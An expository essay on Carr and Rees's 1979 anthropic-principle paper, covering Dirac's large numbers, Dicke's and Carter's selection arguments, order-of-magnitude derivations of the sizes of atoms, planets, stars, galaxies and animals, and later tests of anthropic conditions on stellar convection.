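# Carr and Rees (1979) on observers and the scales of the physical world

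## Large numbers, Dicke and Carter: the argument before 1979

In April 1979 the British astrophysicists Bernard Carr and Martin Rees published *The anthropic principle and the structure of the physical world* in *Nature*. They claim that a few constants of microphysics, together with gravity, essentially determine the basic features of planets, stars and galaxies. They also claim that several features of the universe, some of which life seems to need, depend delicately on apparent coincidences among those constants. The two claims need separate arguments, because the first would hold even in a universe without observers. The second concerns what a universe must be like for anyone to observe it, and the term "anthropic principle" refers to this kind of reasoning.

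Much of the groundwork for Carr and Rees (1979) was in print by 1974. It grew out of an older puzzle about why certain enormous numbers in physics and cosmology agree with one another.

### Constants as pure numbers

The argument depends mainly on three constants. The fine-structure constant, α = e²/ħc, measures the strength of the electric force and is about 1/137. In this formula, which assumes Gaussian units, e is the charge of the electron, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and c is the speed of light. The gravitational fine-structure constant, α_G = Gm_p²/ħc, measures the strength of gravity between two protons and is about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹. Here G is Newton's constant and m_p is the mass of the proton. The third constant is the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, m_e/m_p, which is about 1/1836.

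Physicists compare all three because they are pure numbers. α_G is the same in every system of units, whereas the value of G depends on how the kilogram, metre and second are defined, so nobody learns anything from whether G is large or small. Dividing α by α_G gives about 10³⁶, which is the ratio of the electric repulsion between two protons to their gravitational attraction. This ratio doesn't depend on the distance between the protons, since both forces fall off with its square.

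Dirac (1937) observed in *The Cosmological Constants* that there are more constants of nature than are needed to fix units of length, time and mass, and that the rest can be expressed as pure numbers. One can imagine a future theory that derives 1/137 from small integers and π, but it is much harder to imagine one that derives 10³⁹. Dirac thought that numbers of this size needed a different type of explanation.

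### Dirac's coincidence

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, compared two such numbers. One is the ratio of the electric to the gravitational force between an electron and a proton, 2.3 × 10³⁹. The other is the age of the universe in atomic units. Dirac's unit was e²/m_ec³, about 10⁻²³ seconds, which is roughly the time light needs to cross an electron (treated as a small classical ball of charge). Astronomers at the time put the age of the universe at two billion years. In *A new basis for cosmology*, his longer follow-up paper of 1938, Dirac gives this age as 7 × 10³⁸ units. The correct conversion is 7 × 10³⁹, but both figures happen to be within a factor of about three of the force ratio. With the modern age of 13.8 billion years, the two numbers differ by a factor of about twenty.

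By Dirac's standard, a factor of twenty still counts as agreement. He listed six time units that one can build from the atomic constants, the longest more than a million times the shortest, and picked one near the middle. A few powers of ten either way did not trouble him when the numbers he was comparing were around 10^39.

Dirac reasoned that so close a match presumably reflects some deep connection between atoms and the cosmos. If so, it should hold at all times, not just today. As the universe ages, the force ratio must therefore grow in step, reaching about 10⁵⁰ when the age is 10⁵⁰ units. Measured in atomic units, the electric force stays fixed, so gravity must weaken, with G falling in inverse proportion to the age of the universe. Dirac generalised this into what became known as the large number hypothesis, according to which any two of the very large pure numbers in nature are related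 by a simple mathematical formula with coefficients not far from one.

In 1937 Dirac inferred from his large numbers hypothesis that the number of protons and neutrons in the universe increases as the square of its age. In 1938 he assumed instead that their number stays constant, but his new law of expansion reduced the age of the universe to 700 million years, less than the age of the Earth as measured from radioactive decay. He replied that radioactive decay must have been faster in the past.

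All of this depends on Dirac's inference that because the numbers agree now, they always agree. He had an observation from only one time, and he assumed that this time was not special.

### Dicke's answer

The Princeton physicist Robert Dicke denied that. Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, traces the objection to papers from 1957, in which Dicke remarked in passing that the present age of the universe is "not random but conditioned by biological factors". Dicke made the full argument in 1961.

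It begins with chemistry. Physicists contain carbon, and the early universe produced hydrogen and helium but hardly anything heavier. Stars make the heavier elements by nuclear fusion and scatter them when they explode. So nobody can measure the age of the universe until some stars have lived and died. At a much later time most stars will have burnt out, and planets with a warm sun will be scarce. Anyone who does measure the age should therefore expect an answer comparable with the lifetime of a star. And the lifetime of a star depends on the constants. In Dicke's estimate it is roughly

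t ≈ ħ/(m_pc²α_G).

The quantity ħ/(m_pc²) is a natural unit of time for the proton, about 7 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds. A star lives for about 1/α_G of these units. The force ratio that impressed Dirac equals (α/α_G)(m_p/m_e), so it also contains 1/α_G. The age of the universe in proton units matches this ratio, to within moderate factors, because observers live at about the time when the two numbers agree. G can stay constant throughout. When the age reaches 10⁵⁰ units, the two numbers will differ greatly, and there will probably be no observers left. This is a selection effect, a bias in what people observe that comes from the conditions they need to observe it.

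The formula gives 1.2 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 4 million years, whereas the Sun's lifetime is about ten billion years. The result is too short by a factor of more than two thousand. That is a large error even for an order-of-magnitude estimate, which drops numerical factors and is meant to be right within about a power of ten.

The missing factors can be found from the definition of a star's lifetime, which is the energy it can release divided by the rate at which it radiates. Brandon Carter, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, worked out the radiation rate in a preprint, *The Significance of Numerical Coincidences in Nature* (1967). As an example, we can consider a star with a mass of m_p/α_G^(3/2), a little under twice the Sun's.

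- Light cannot stream straight out of the centre, because electrons scatter it on the way. This slows the loss of energy and puts a factor α²(m_p/m_e)² into the lifetime. That is (1836/137)², or about 180, and it raises 4 million years to 680 million.
- Carter's formula for the luminosity also contains a plain numerical factor of about one thousandth. Most of it arises because radiation supplies only about a hundredth of the pressure inside such a star. The lifetime goes up to 680 billion years.
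- Fusion releases only about a hundredth of the energy locked up in the mass of the fuel. That brings the lifetime down to about 7 billion years.

The result is close to ten billion years partly by luck. The Sun is lighter than the star in the example, which lengthens its life. But as Fred Adams notes in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019), stars like the Sun burn only about a tenth of their fuel in their main, hydrogen-burning phase, which shortens it. The scaling holds under every correction. If gravity were ten times weaker and the other constants were unchanged, stars would live about ten times as long.

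A star's lifetime also depends strongly on its mass. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2023) gives a formula, with its coefficient fitted to the Sun, in which the lifetime falls as the 5/2 power of the mass. By that formula a star of twenty solar masses lasts only about 6 million years, and such stars are the first to explode and spread carbon. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (2019) presents Dicke's reasoning with the lifetime of the shortest-lived star as the strict lower limit on the age of an inhabited universe. So the need for carbon does not by itself require the universe to be billions of years old. One has to add that life takes a long time to evolve and needs a steady star while it does.

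The upper limit is even less sharp. Small stars burn long after the Sun has died, and Dicke's argument does not rule out life around them. We can only say that observers become less likely. Craig Hogan, in *Why the Universe is Just So Old*, points to the birth rate of stars, which has dropped almost tenfold since the solar system formed. Dicke's window is therefore several powers of ten wide, with no sharp upper end. That is precise enough for Dicke's purpose, since Dirac had allowed himself a similar margin.

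Dicke's argument required an evolving universe. In the steady-state theory, a rival of the Big Bang theory in 1961, the universe is infinitely old and its expansion rate has no connection with the lifetimes of stars. John Barrow, writing for the website Counterbalance, points out that a supporter of the steady-state theory would have had to call the match between the two a complete coincidence.

Dicke's argument shows why the age at which observers find the universe scales with 1/α_G, but it does not explain why α_G is so small. Kragh reports that Dicke turned to Mach's principle to explain this, the idea that a body's inertia derives from all the other matter in the universe, and conceded that the answer might not be very satisfactory.

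Dirac replied briefly in *Nature* that habitable planets could exist only for a limited period on Dicke's view, but forever on his own. He saw no decisive argument on either side, and added: "I prefer the one that allows the possibility of endless life." Kragh shows that this preference was long-standing, since Dirac had already described the endless future of the human race as an article of faith in private notes of 1933. It is a weak defence of the hypothesis, because Dirac had offered the coincidence as evidence that gravity changes, and the coincidence is no longer evidence for this once ordinary physics accounts for it. The explanation could have been given before 1961. In *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning* (2007), Carter remarks that Eddington and others had made the lifetimes of stars intelligible at about the time when Dirac was clarifying quantum theory.

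### Carter's two principles

Carter came to the subject without knowing Dicke's work. He had learned of Dirac's hypothesis as a student, from Hermann Bondi's textbook *Cosmology*, and the 1967 preprint was the first half of his attempt to make the hypothesis unnecessary. (The preprint's introduction calls the hypothesis unjustified, although Kragh writes that the preprint does not mention it.) Carter took six quantities as given: the strengths of the strong, electromagnetic and gravitational forces, and the masses of the electron, the pion and the neutron relative to the proton. From these he estimated the masses, temperatures and luminosities of stars, and he found that nearly all the huge numbers in astrophysics are simple powers of α_G.

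One of the physicists Carter criticized was Pascual Jordan, a German who had noticed that the largest common stars contain about 10⁵⁹ protons and neutrons. Jordan saw a link with Dirac's large numbers and concluded that some cosmic process must create matter directly in the form of stars. Carter showed that the standard theory of stars already yields the figure.

Observers play no part in any of this. Carter did notice that much depends on the values of some constants. For example, if the neutron were lighter than the proton by more than the mass of an electron, protons would decay and hydrogen would not exist. But he drew no conclusion about whether observers could exist in such a world. He also left the lifetimes of stars, which connect the constants with the age of the universe, to a second part.

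In 1968 Carter spent time at Princeton and learned of Dicke's papers. According to George Ellis's *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"*, a further preprint from that year, which few people saw, connected the constants with observers by imagining many universes. Carter spoke on the subject at Princeton in February 1970. In September 1973, at the suggestion of the physicist John Wheeler, he spoke again at a meeting in Cracow for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth, and the talk was published in 1974.

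In *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter accepts that humans are not at the centre of the universe. He objects to the further dogma, which he associates with Copernicus's admirers, that the human situation cannot be special in any way. His reason is that observers can exist only where and when conditions allow. He then sorts three coincidences from Bondi's book by what is needed to predict them.

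The first coincidence is Jordan's, and ordinary physics predicts it without reference to observers. The second is Dirac's, and Carter follows Dicke in explaining it. Predicting it requires the principle that our place and time in the universe must be compatible with our existence as observers, which Carter calls the weak anthropic principle.

The third coincidence links the average density of matter to the rate at which the universe expands, or equivalently, puts the number of particles in the visible universe at about 1/α_G². To explain it, Carter has to ask what kinds of universe could contain observers. If space has too much positive curvature, the universe collapses before stars have lived out their lives, and if it has too much negative curvature, matter flies apart too fast for galaxies to form. Observers therefore need a universe with little curvature, and in such a universe, given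 the observed proportion of matter to radiation, the density and the expansion rate match. This prediction needs the strong anthropic principle, under which the universe, together with its constants, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some point in its history.

Carter uses "must" to express an inference: observers exist, so the constants must lie in the range that permits observers. He paraphrases Descartes, "cogito ergo mundus talis est" (I think, therefore the world is such as it is). Ellis likewise reads the principle as a prediction, not an explanation. The word has caused persistent confusion because it sounds as though the universe were obliged to produce observers.

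The weak principle can explain something where the strong one only predicts, because Dicke's argument selects among many times and places that really exist, most of them without observers. The constants, as far as anyone can tell, have only one set of values, and saying that observers could not have found other values does not explain why these ones exist. The strong principle can explain them if there are many universes with different constants, since observers will then find themselves in one of the habitable ones. These other universes have to be real, because merely possible ones would leave the actual constants unexplained. Carter calls such a collection a "world ensemble", now usually called a multiverse, and he introduces it "as a last resort, when no stronger physical argument is available". Kragh attaches the ensemble to the weak principle, but Carter clearly says that the weak principle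 can give a complete physical explanation without it.

To explain why a constant has roughly the value it has, and not just why it falls in some permitted range, one also needs a rule for how common each value is across the ensemble. Carter tried this on α_G, which Dicke had left unexplained. He speculated that planets might form only around stars that have passed through a strongly convective phase, in which moving gas carries the heat, and that such stars could not exist if gravity were stronger. If the ensemble also favours values of α_G near one, which was another guess, most observers should find gravity about as strong as planets allow. Carter thought this was close to what we find.

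Carter defended the ensemble of universes by comparing it with Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe has many equally real branches, but said he would be happier with a deeper theory that derives the constants. In the meantime, he thought it worthwhile to explore systematically how the existence of observers limits each constant. If strict limits kept turning up while attempts at a deeper theory kept failing, that would be some evidence for taking the ensemble seriously. Carr and Rees took up this survey five years later, covering a much wider range of objects than the stars Carter had considered.

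## How the paper derives the sizes of planets, stars and galaxies

*The anthropic principle and the structure of the physical world* covers the objects themselves before it turns to observers. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had tried something similar in his 1975 *Science* article *Of Atoms, Mountains, and Stars*. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Victor Weisskopf*, he says that six quantities should be enough to express the properties of matter on Earth: the masses of the proton and electron, the electron's charge, the speed of light, Newton's constant and Planck's constant. Carr and Rees extend this approach to galaxies and write the results in terms of α, α_G and m_e/m_p.

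Carr and Rees use nearly the same method for each object. They find the size at which two competing energies, or two competing times, are equal. Haubold and Mathai give a compact version of most of the derivations in *Structure of the Universe*.

### From the atom to the largest planet

In a hydrogen atom, the electron's electrical energy falls as it gets closer to the proton, in proportion to e²/r. But an electron confined within a distance r has a momentum of at least about ħ/r, and therefore a kinetic energy of about ħ²/(2m_er²). This rises faster than the electrical energy falls. The total is lowest at the Bohr radius,

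a₀ = ħ²/(m_ee²) = ħ/(αm_ec) ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ m.

Heavier atoms are not much larger than hydrogen atoms. Ianni, Mannarelli and Rossi (2021), in *A new approach to dark matter from the mass-radius diagram*, put atomic radii at one to four times a₀. Solid matter consists of atoms in contact, so its density should be about one proton mass per a₀³, or 11,000 kilograms per cubic metre. Iron's density is 7,900 and the Earth's average density is 5,500.

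Now consider a cold ball of N hydrogen atoms. Its radius is about N^(1/3)a₀, so the gravitational energy per atom is about N^(2/3)Gm_p²/a₀. This increases with N. The electrical energy that holds each atom together stays at about e²/a₀, because an atom interacts electrically only with its neighbours. The two energies are equal when

N ≈ (e²/Gm_p²)^(3/2) = (α/α_G)^(3/2) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵⁴.

That is a mass of 2.3 × 10²⁷ kilograms and a radius of 59,000 kilometres, compared with 1.9 × 10²⁷ kilograms and about 70,000 kilometres for Jupiter.

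In heavier bodies, gravity crushes the atoms and frees their electrons, and adding mass then makes the body smaller. The estimate therefore limits a planet's size more than it limits its mass. In *The Astronomical Reach of Fundamental Physics*, Burrows and Ostriker (2014) define their largest rocky planet as the one whose radius would shrink if it gained mass. They point out that ħ, c and the electron's mass cancel from the formula for this planet's mass, which leaves only the proton's mass and the ratio of the electric to the gravitational force.

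Later versions give different limiting masses for planets made of heavier atoms. In the formula of Ianni and colleagues, the limiting mass falls roughly as the square of the molecular weight. For silicon dioxide it gives 8.6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, close to the Earth's 6 × 10²⁴. The agreement is partly luck, because the Earth's average atomic weight is only about 33, and with that value the same formula gives four Earth masses. Burrows and Ostriker find a limit of about the mass of Jupiter for both hydrogen and iron. The results differ because Ianni and colleagues give each molecule the same electrical energy however many electrons it has, while Burrows and Ostriker include the pressure of all the electrons.

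Weisskopf's limit on the height of mountains follows from a similar balance. A mountain sinks if its weight can break the bonds in the rock underneath. Ianni and colleagues take the energy needed to break these bonds to be about a hundredth of the atomic energy and get a maximum height of 30 to 60 kilometres on Earth. The tallest mountains rise about 10 kilometres from their base. On a small enough body, the maximum height is comparable to the radius, which is why small asteroids can have irregular shapes.

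### Stars

A star forms from a cloud of gas that contracts under its own gravity. The cloud gets hotter as it contracts, because only part of the gravitational energy released escapes as light. The heating stops when the electrons become degenerate. No two electrons can occupy the same quantum state, so when the average distance between particles is d, each electron has a momentum of at least about ħ/d. The resulting pressure can support the body even at absolute zero.

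Haubold and Mathai write the balance of energies per particle as

kT + ħ²/(2m_ed²) ≈ GMm_p/R ≈ (N/N₀)^(2/3)ħc/d, with N₀ = α_G^(−3/2).

Here T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and N is the number of protons. N₀ is about 2.2 × 10⁵⁷ protons, or 1.85 solar masses. When d is large, the degeneracy term is negligible and the temperature rises as 1/d. But the degeneracy term grows as 1/d², so the temperature eventually peaks, at

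kT_max ≈ ½(N/N₀)^(4/3)m_ec².

Further contraction cools the gas. A body that is still too cold for fusion at the peak never becomes a star.

For a mass of N₀ protons, the peak temperature is about three billion degrees, far more than hydrogen fusion needs. Haubold and Mathai put the ignition energy at about a hundredth of m_ec², which corresponds to some 60 million degrees. Because the mass varies only as the 3/4 power of the temperature, the minimum mass for fusion is still within a factor of about twenty of N₀, at 0.1 solar masses. (Haubold and Mathai quote 0.1N₀, or about 0.2 solar masses.) This is close to the mass of the smallest real stars, about 0.08 solar masses, but the agreement depends on the rather high ignition temperature. Burrows and Ostriker prefer 3.5 million degrees, and they recover 0.1 solar masses only by keeping numerical factors that the simple version drops.

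Burrows and Ostriker also derive the ignition temperature itself, which the textbook argument takes as given. Protons repel each other, so to fuse they must tunnel through an electrical barrier, and the chance of this depends on α and on their speed. From this they find that the ignition energy is proportional to α²m_pc², with a coefficient that they treat as a universal number. The smallest star then contains about

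(α/α_G)^(3/2)(m_p/m_e)^(3/4)

protons. This is the mass of the largest planet multiplied by 1836^(3/4), or 280. The actual ratio of the smallest star to Jupiter is about 80. On this account, there is a gap between planets and stars because the proton is so much heavier than the electron.

Radiation pressure limits how massive a star can be. Gas pressure is about kT/d³ and radiation pressure is about (kT)⁴/(ħc)³, so the ratio of radiation pressure to gas pressure is about (kTd/ħc)³. In a star without much degeneracy, the balance of energies makes this ratio about (N/N₀)². When N is above N₀, radiation provides most of the star's support. Such a star is barely stable, because its pressure rises only slightly faster than gravity when it is compressed, and a disturbance can throw off its outer layers.

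The numerical factor in this limit is uncertain. Haubold and Mathai put it at about 10N₀, or 20 solar masses, and Ianni and colleagues put it at 32N₀, or 60 solar masses. Burrows and Ostriker cite indications that the limit is 50 to 150 times the maximum mass of a white dwarf, or roughly 70 to 220 solar masses. Some known stars exceed 100 solar masses. So N₀ lies within the range of real stellar masses, but this range covers more than three powers of ten.

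White dwarfs, the burnt-out cores of stars, have a maximum mass near N₀ for a related reason. At that mass their electrons move at close to the speed of light, so the degeneracy energy grows only as 1/d, as the gravitational energy does, and contraction can no longer restore the balance. The exact limit, the Chandrasekhar mass, is 1.4 solar masses. The corresponding radius is α_G^(−1/2)ħ/(m_ec), or about 5,000 kilometres. Sirius B, the nearest white dwarf, has a radius of just under 6,000 kilometres.

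Replacing the electron's mass with the proton's in the formula for a white dwarf's radius gives the radius of a neutron star, which is therefore about 1836 times smaller. To calculate the greatest mass a neutron star can have, Burrows and Ostriker need the mass of the pion as well as the three constants that Carr and Rees mainly use. The pion carries the force between protons and neutrons, and its mass sets the density of nuclear matter.

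### Galaxies

For galaxies the comparison is between two times. A gas cloud of mass M and radius R collapses under gravity in a time of about (GM/R³)^(−1/2). The collapse heats the gas to kT ≈ GMm_p/R, and the pressure of the hot gas will halt it unless the gas can radiate the heat away fast enough. Very hot gas radiates mainly when protons deflect passing electrons, and in that case it cools in a time of about

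t_cool ≈ [m_e²c³/(αe⁴n)](kT/m_ec²)^(1/2),

where n is the number of particles per unit volume.

Substituting for n and T makes the cooling time proportional to R^(5/2)/M^(1/2) and the collapse time proportional to R^(3/2)/M^(1/2). The mass cancels from their ratio, so gas of any mass cools faster than it collapses once it is inside a certain radius:

R_g ≈ (α⁴/α_G)(m_p/m_e)^(1/2)a₀ ≈ 115,000 light years.

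Haubold and Mathai quote a figure of about 245,000 light years from a more careful calculation. Most stars in the Milky Way's disc lie within 50,000 light years of its centre, but the galaxy's gas and dark matter extend much further.

To get a mass, one needs the temperature at which this type of cooling stops being the main one. Below an energy of about α²m_ec² per particle, electrons recombine with protons, and the gas loses heat more quickly. A cloud with this temperature at the radius R_g contains

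(α⁵/α_G²)(m_p/m_e)^(1/2)

protons, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ solar masses. Lighter clouds cool easily and break up into stars, while heavier ones remain as hot gas until they have slowly shrunk to R_g. The formula should therefore describe large galaxies, not the smallest ones.

Silk (1977), in *Cosmogony and the magnitude of the dimensionless gravitational coupling constant*, had earlier given the characteristic mass of a galaxy as that of α⁵/α_G² protons or neutrons, about 5 × 10⁸ solar masses. Carr and Rees's formula gives a mass larger by a factor of (m_p/m_e)^(1/2), or 43. Burrows and Ostriker put the stars of a typical large galaxy at around 10¹¹ solar masses, so Silk's formula is too low by a factor of 200 and Carr and Rees's by a factor of five. Burrows and Ostriker restore a numerical factor of about 11 from another of Silk's papers, which makes the Carr and Rees estimate slightly too high.

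The estimate for galaxies is the least secure of the astronomical estimates. According to *Constraints on Alternate Universes* (2015), galaxies range from about 10⁷ to 10¹³ solar masses, a factor of a thousand on either side of the predicted scale. Burrows and Ostriker attribute the largest galaxies to mergers in the centres of galaxy clusters, and the scarcity of small ones to exploding stars and stellar winds, which drive out the gas. Haubold and Mathai caution that the properties of galaxies may instead come from irregularities in the early universe, which the cooling argument leaves out.

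The galaxy mass is also unusually sensitive to the strength of electricity, because it depends on the fifth power of α. *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* calculates that if α were about 1,700 times smaller and everything else were unchanged, the galaxy mass would fall below that of the smallest star.

### The human body

Carr and Rees also relate the mass of a human being to the other scales. In *The Anthropic Principle*, Carr (2022) describes a human's mass as roughly the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the masses of an atom and a planet. For a proton and the largest planet, this mean is 2 kilograms, and a 70-kilogram person is 35 times as heavy.

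William Press gave a physical reason for such a relation in *Man's Size in Terms of Fundamental Constants* (1980). An animal should be able to fall over without breaking. If it contains n atoms and is about n^(1/3)a₀ tall, the energy of its fall grows as n^(4/3), while the energy needed to break it grows only as n^(2/3), the number of bonds across a section through its body. If the two energies are equal for an animal at the surface of the largest planet, n is the square root of the number of atoms in the planet, and the animal's height is (α/α_G)^(1/4)a₀, or 5.6 centimetres.

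Press wanted a habitable planet, whose atmosphere has lost its hydrogen but kept its heavier gases, at a temperature where complicated molecules survive and react. Page (2007), in *The Height of a Giraffe*, drops the numerical factors from this condition and gets 1.4 Earth masses. The calculated temperature is about 7,400 kelvin, 25 times too high, but other errors cancel most of the effect on the mass. The calculation also uses the factor (m_e/m_p)^(1/2) to represent how much weaker molecular bonds are than atomic ones. When the physicist Rudolf Peierls objected to this factor, Press agreed that it was a mnemonic that happens to give the right number. The geometric-mean relation still holds on this planet, which is smaller than Jupiter, but the animal weighs only about 100 grams.

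Press's own figure for human height was 2.6 centimetres. He attributed the low result to treating the body as brittle, with all the energy of a fall concentrated on one plane of atoms, whereas the long molecules in flesh spread the stress through a larger volume. In a 1983 paper, Press and Alan Lightman noted that the same formula gives the size of the largest water drop that can hang from a ceiling.

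Page uses overheating rather than falling to limit an animal's size, building on Press and Lightman's estimates of how hard an animal can work. An animal loses heat through its skin at a rate proportional to its height h. To run, it needs enough power to jump about its own height, and this power grows as h^(7/2). The two rates are equal at a height of about (α/α_G)^(3/10)a₀, or 3.6 metres. *Anthropic Estimates for Many Parameters of Physics and Astronomy* (2017) gives the tallest recorded giraffe as 5.88 metres. The formula is less accurate for mass, since it implies about 500 tonnes, some 40 times the mass of the heaviest elephant.

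Raising the exponent from 1/4 to 3/10 improves the height estimate, multiplying it by 64 because α/α_G is about 10³⁶. In *Objective and subjective time in anthropic reasoning*, Carter suggests a different limit, set by the pressures and tensions that living tissue can sustain, and Page calculates that it would allow animals 3,200 metres tall. Plausible assumptions thus lead to heights from 2.6 centimetres to 3.2 kilometres. Page could compare his estimates with the height of a real giraffe. Physics restricts the size of animals, but the calculated height depends on which biological limit one chooses.

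### Mass and size on one diagram

Ianni and colleagues, building on Weisskopf and on Carr and Rees, use modern data to plot all these objects by mass and radius on logarithmic scales. Two lines bound the region where objects can exist. The first is the black-hole line, R = 2GM/c², because an object of mass M with a smaller radius would collapse. The second is the quantum line, R = h/(Mc), where h = 2πħ, because a particle of mass M cannot be localised more tightly than this. The lines meet near 2 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms, the Planck mass.

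Objects between these boundaries lie in bands. Atoms, asteroids and planets follow a line of constant density, M ∝ R³, and most ordinary stars lie near it, though with more scatter. Nuclei and neutron stars lie on a parallel line, at densities about 10¹⁴ times higher. Large parts of the diagram are empty, some because objects there are physically impossible, while others may be empty only because no natural process makes such objects.

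Ianni and colleagues extend the atomic line down to the quantum line and find a mass of 0.4 MeV (in energy units), near the electron's 0.511 MeV. Extending the nuclear line in the same way gives 600 MeV, compared with the proton's 938 MeV. They then draw a line through star clusters, galaxies and clusters of galaxies, and extend it to propose a dark-matter particle with a mass of 0.001 to 0.1 electronvolts.

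This last step is weak. For matter with one proton per a₀³, the atomic line meets the quantum line at a mass of [m_p(2παm_e)³]^(1/4). This mass is close to the electron's only because of the particular values of α and m_p/m_e, so the method cannot be relied on to identify which particle determines a line.

### The size of the observable universe

None of these balances assumes that observers exist. Even the estimates for animals only show how large an animal could be, given the constants, and nothing about the constants is inferred from the existence of animals. Carr therefore lists such relations as "natural" coincidences, separate from those that involve a selection effect.

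Carr and Rees note that a planet's size is the geometric mean of the sizes of an atom and the observable universe. The largest planet has a radius of (α/α_G)^(1/2)a₀, so the relation requires the universe to measure about (α/α_G)a₀, or 7 billion light years. Light has had 13.8 billion years to travel. The relation holds only for a limited time, because the size of the observable universe is not set by a balance of forces and increases every year.

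Expressed as a time, the length is ħ/(m_ec²α_G), which is Dicke's estimate of a star's lifetime with the electron's mass in place of the proton's. The match with the present age of the universe therefore depends on Dicke's selection effect, and Carr remarks that without it there is "no particular reason" for the size we see.

Uzan (2024), in *Fundamental constants*, credits Carr and Rees with showing how to scale up from atoms to the cosmos using only combinations of α, α_G and m_e/m_p. These constants are enough to derive sizes up to those of galaxies, but the size of the observable universe also depends on its age. Page (2011), in *Ab Initio Estimates of the Size of the Observable Universe*, calculates that age from the constants, but he also relies on anthropic predictions and assumptions about a multiverse.

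## The conditions observers add, and how later calculations tested them

The formulas for planets, stars and galaxies hold for a wide range of values of α, α_G and m_e/m_p. In *The anthropic principle and the structure of the physical world*, Carr and Rees also ask which values allow observers to exist. Physicists have since tested three of their conditions in some detail, on the outer layers of stars, the strength of the weak nuclear force and the binding of the lightest nuclei. Each condition combines a claim about physics, that certain values of the constants allow a certain object to exist, with a claim about life, that observers need that object. The claims about physics have mostly held up, but the claims about life have done much worse.

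### Convective stars and planets

Moving gas carries heat through the outer layers of a convective star, while light does so in a radiative one. A cool surface favours convection, because cool gas keeps some of its electrons and then blocks more light. Apart from numerical factors, gas does this below a temperature of α²m_ec²/k, so the kind of star depends on whether its surface is hotter or cooler than that.

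The surface temperature follows from results already derived. Take a star of N₀ = α_G^(−3/2) protons. Dividing its energy by its lifetime gives a luminosity of about α_G^(−1/2)α^(−2)m_e²c⁴/ħ. Hydrogen ignites at an energy of about α²m_pc² per particle, which gives a radius of about α_G^(−1/2)ħ/(α²m_pc). The power radiated from each square metre varies as the fourth power of the surface temperature T, and so

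(kT)⁴ ~ α_G^(1/2)α²(m_em_p)²c⁸.

Setting kT equal to α²m_ec² gives Carter's condition:

α_G ~ α¹²(m_e/m_p)⁴.

If gravity were much stronger than this, ordinary stars would have hot surfaces and be radiative. Carter thought planets might then fail to form. Carr and Rees added the opposite limit. If gravity were much weaker, all stars would be convective, and in their view only radiative stars end as supernovae, which scatter heavy elements. Observers who need both planets and heavy elements should therefore find the two sides roughly equal. Page (2003) calculates in *Anthropic Estimates of the Charge and Mass of the Proton* that the measured α_G is 2.9 times the right-hand side.

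That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two large errors cancel when the simple derivation sets one temperature equal to the other. Both temperatures come out above 300,000 kelvin, about sixty times the temperature of the Sun's surface. If only one had been wrong by a factor of sixty, the predicted α_G would have been wrong by a factor of about 10¹⁴, because a star's surface temperature varies only as the eighth root of α_G.

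To relate α_G to α alone, Carr and Rees used a second condition, m_e/m_p ~ 10α², which they based on four coincidences in nuclear physics that observers may need. Substituting it gives

α_G ~ α¹²(10α²)⁴ = 10⁴α²⁰.

They then dropped the factor of 10⁴ and wrote α_G ~ α²⁰. The measured α_G is about 32,000 times α²⁰, mostly because they dropped that factor. But raising α by a factor of only 1.7, from 1/137 to about 1/82, would make the two equal.

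Carr (2007), in *Universe or Multiverse?*, still regards this as the most striking of the coincidences, because of the high power of α. But the power is high largely because α_G enters the temperature only as an eighth root, so solving for α_G raises everything else to the eighth power. The exponent also depends on how one approximates the mass ratio. In a later note to his 1967 preprint, Carter used m_e/m_p ≈ α^(3/2), which happens to be accurate to about 15 per cent. The condition then becomes α_G ~ α¹⁸, which holds to within a factor of 1.7.

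The dropped factor matters for real stars too. Uzan gives the mass that separates convective from radiative stars as α_G^(−2)α¹⁰m_p, which is a hundredth of the Sun's mass and too light to be a star. Restoring the actual mass ratio in place of α² raises it to 1.1 solar masses. According to McCullen Sandora's paper on stars in the series *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, stars below 0.35 solar masses are convective and those above 1.5 are radiative, with the Sun in between.

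The proposed link between convective stars and planets was that young convective stars have strong winds, which might help rocky planets to form. Carter's *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (2006) still describes convection as "probably important for the creation of planets". Fred Adams rejects the link in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*. Planets form in discs of gas and dust, which astronomers find around nearly all young stars. They may grow by gradually building up solid cores or by the collapse of part of the disc under its own gravity, but neither process depends on the star's interior. Astronomers have also found planets around massive stars without convective zones, around white dwarfs and around pulsars (spinning neutron stars).

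Adams calls the case against Carter's suggestion definitive, but the observations alone don't quite settle it. Most stars, including the Sun, are convective when young, and Carter's suggestion concerned that early phase. A planet now circling a white dwarf may be older than the white dwarf. The argument from discs is stronger because it would apply even if no star were ever convective. Sandora's companion paper, also titled *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, likewise finds that planets are a generic feature of universes with different constants.

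The opposite limit is also doubtful. If massive stars were fully convective, they would stir their carbon and oxygen down into the core and burn them into heavier elements before exploding. But Adams points out that stars with about the Sun's mass or somewhat more burn helium into carbon and oxygen and go no further, so they could supply both elements.

The coincidence in Carter's equation may instead matter to life because it makes the energy of starlight comparable with the energy that holds molecules together. Press and Lightman argued in 1983 that light from much hotter stars would damage living tissue, while light from much cooler ones would be useless for photosynthesis. *Life at the Interface of Particle Physics and String Theory* (2013) treats this as perhaps more credible than Carter's own argument about planets.

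Sandora tested both ideas by imagining universes in which α, m_e/m_p and the strength of gravity all vary. He assumed that every value of α is equally common and that the other two constants are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. He calculated how likely a typical observer would be to measure values at least as extreme as ours. If the number of observers is proportional to the number of stars, the probability is 0.20 for α and 0.44 for m_e/m_p, but only about 4 in 10 million for gravity. Stronger gravity makes stars smaller and more numerous, so most observers should measure much stronger gravity than we do.

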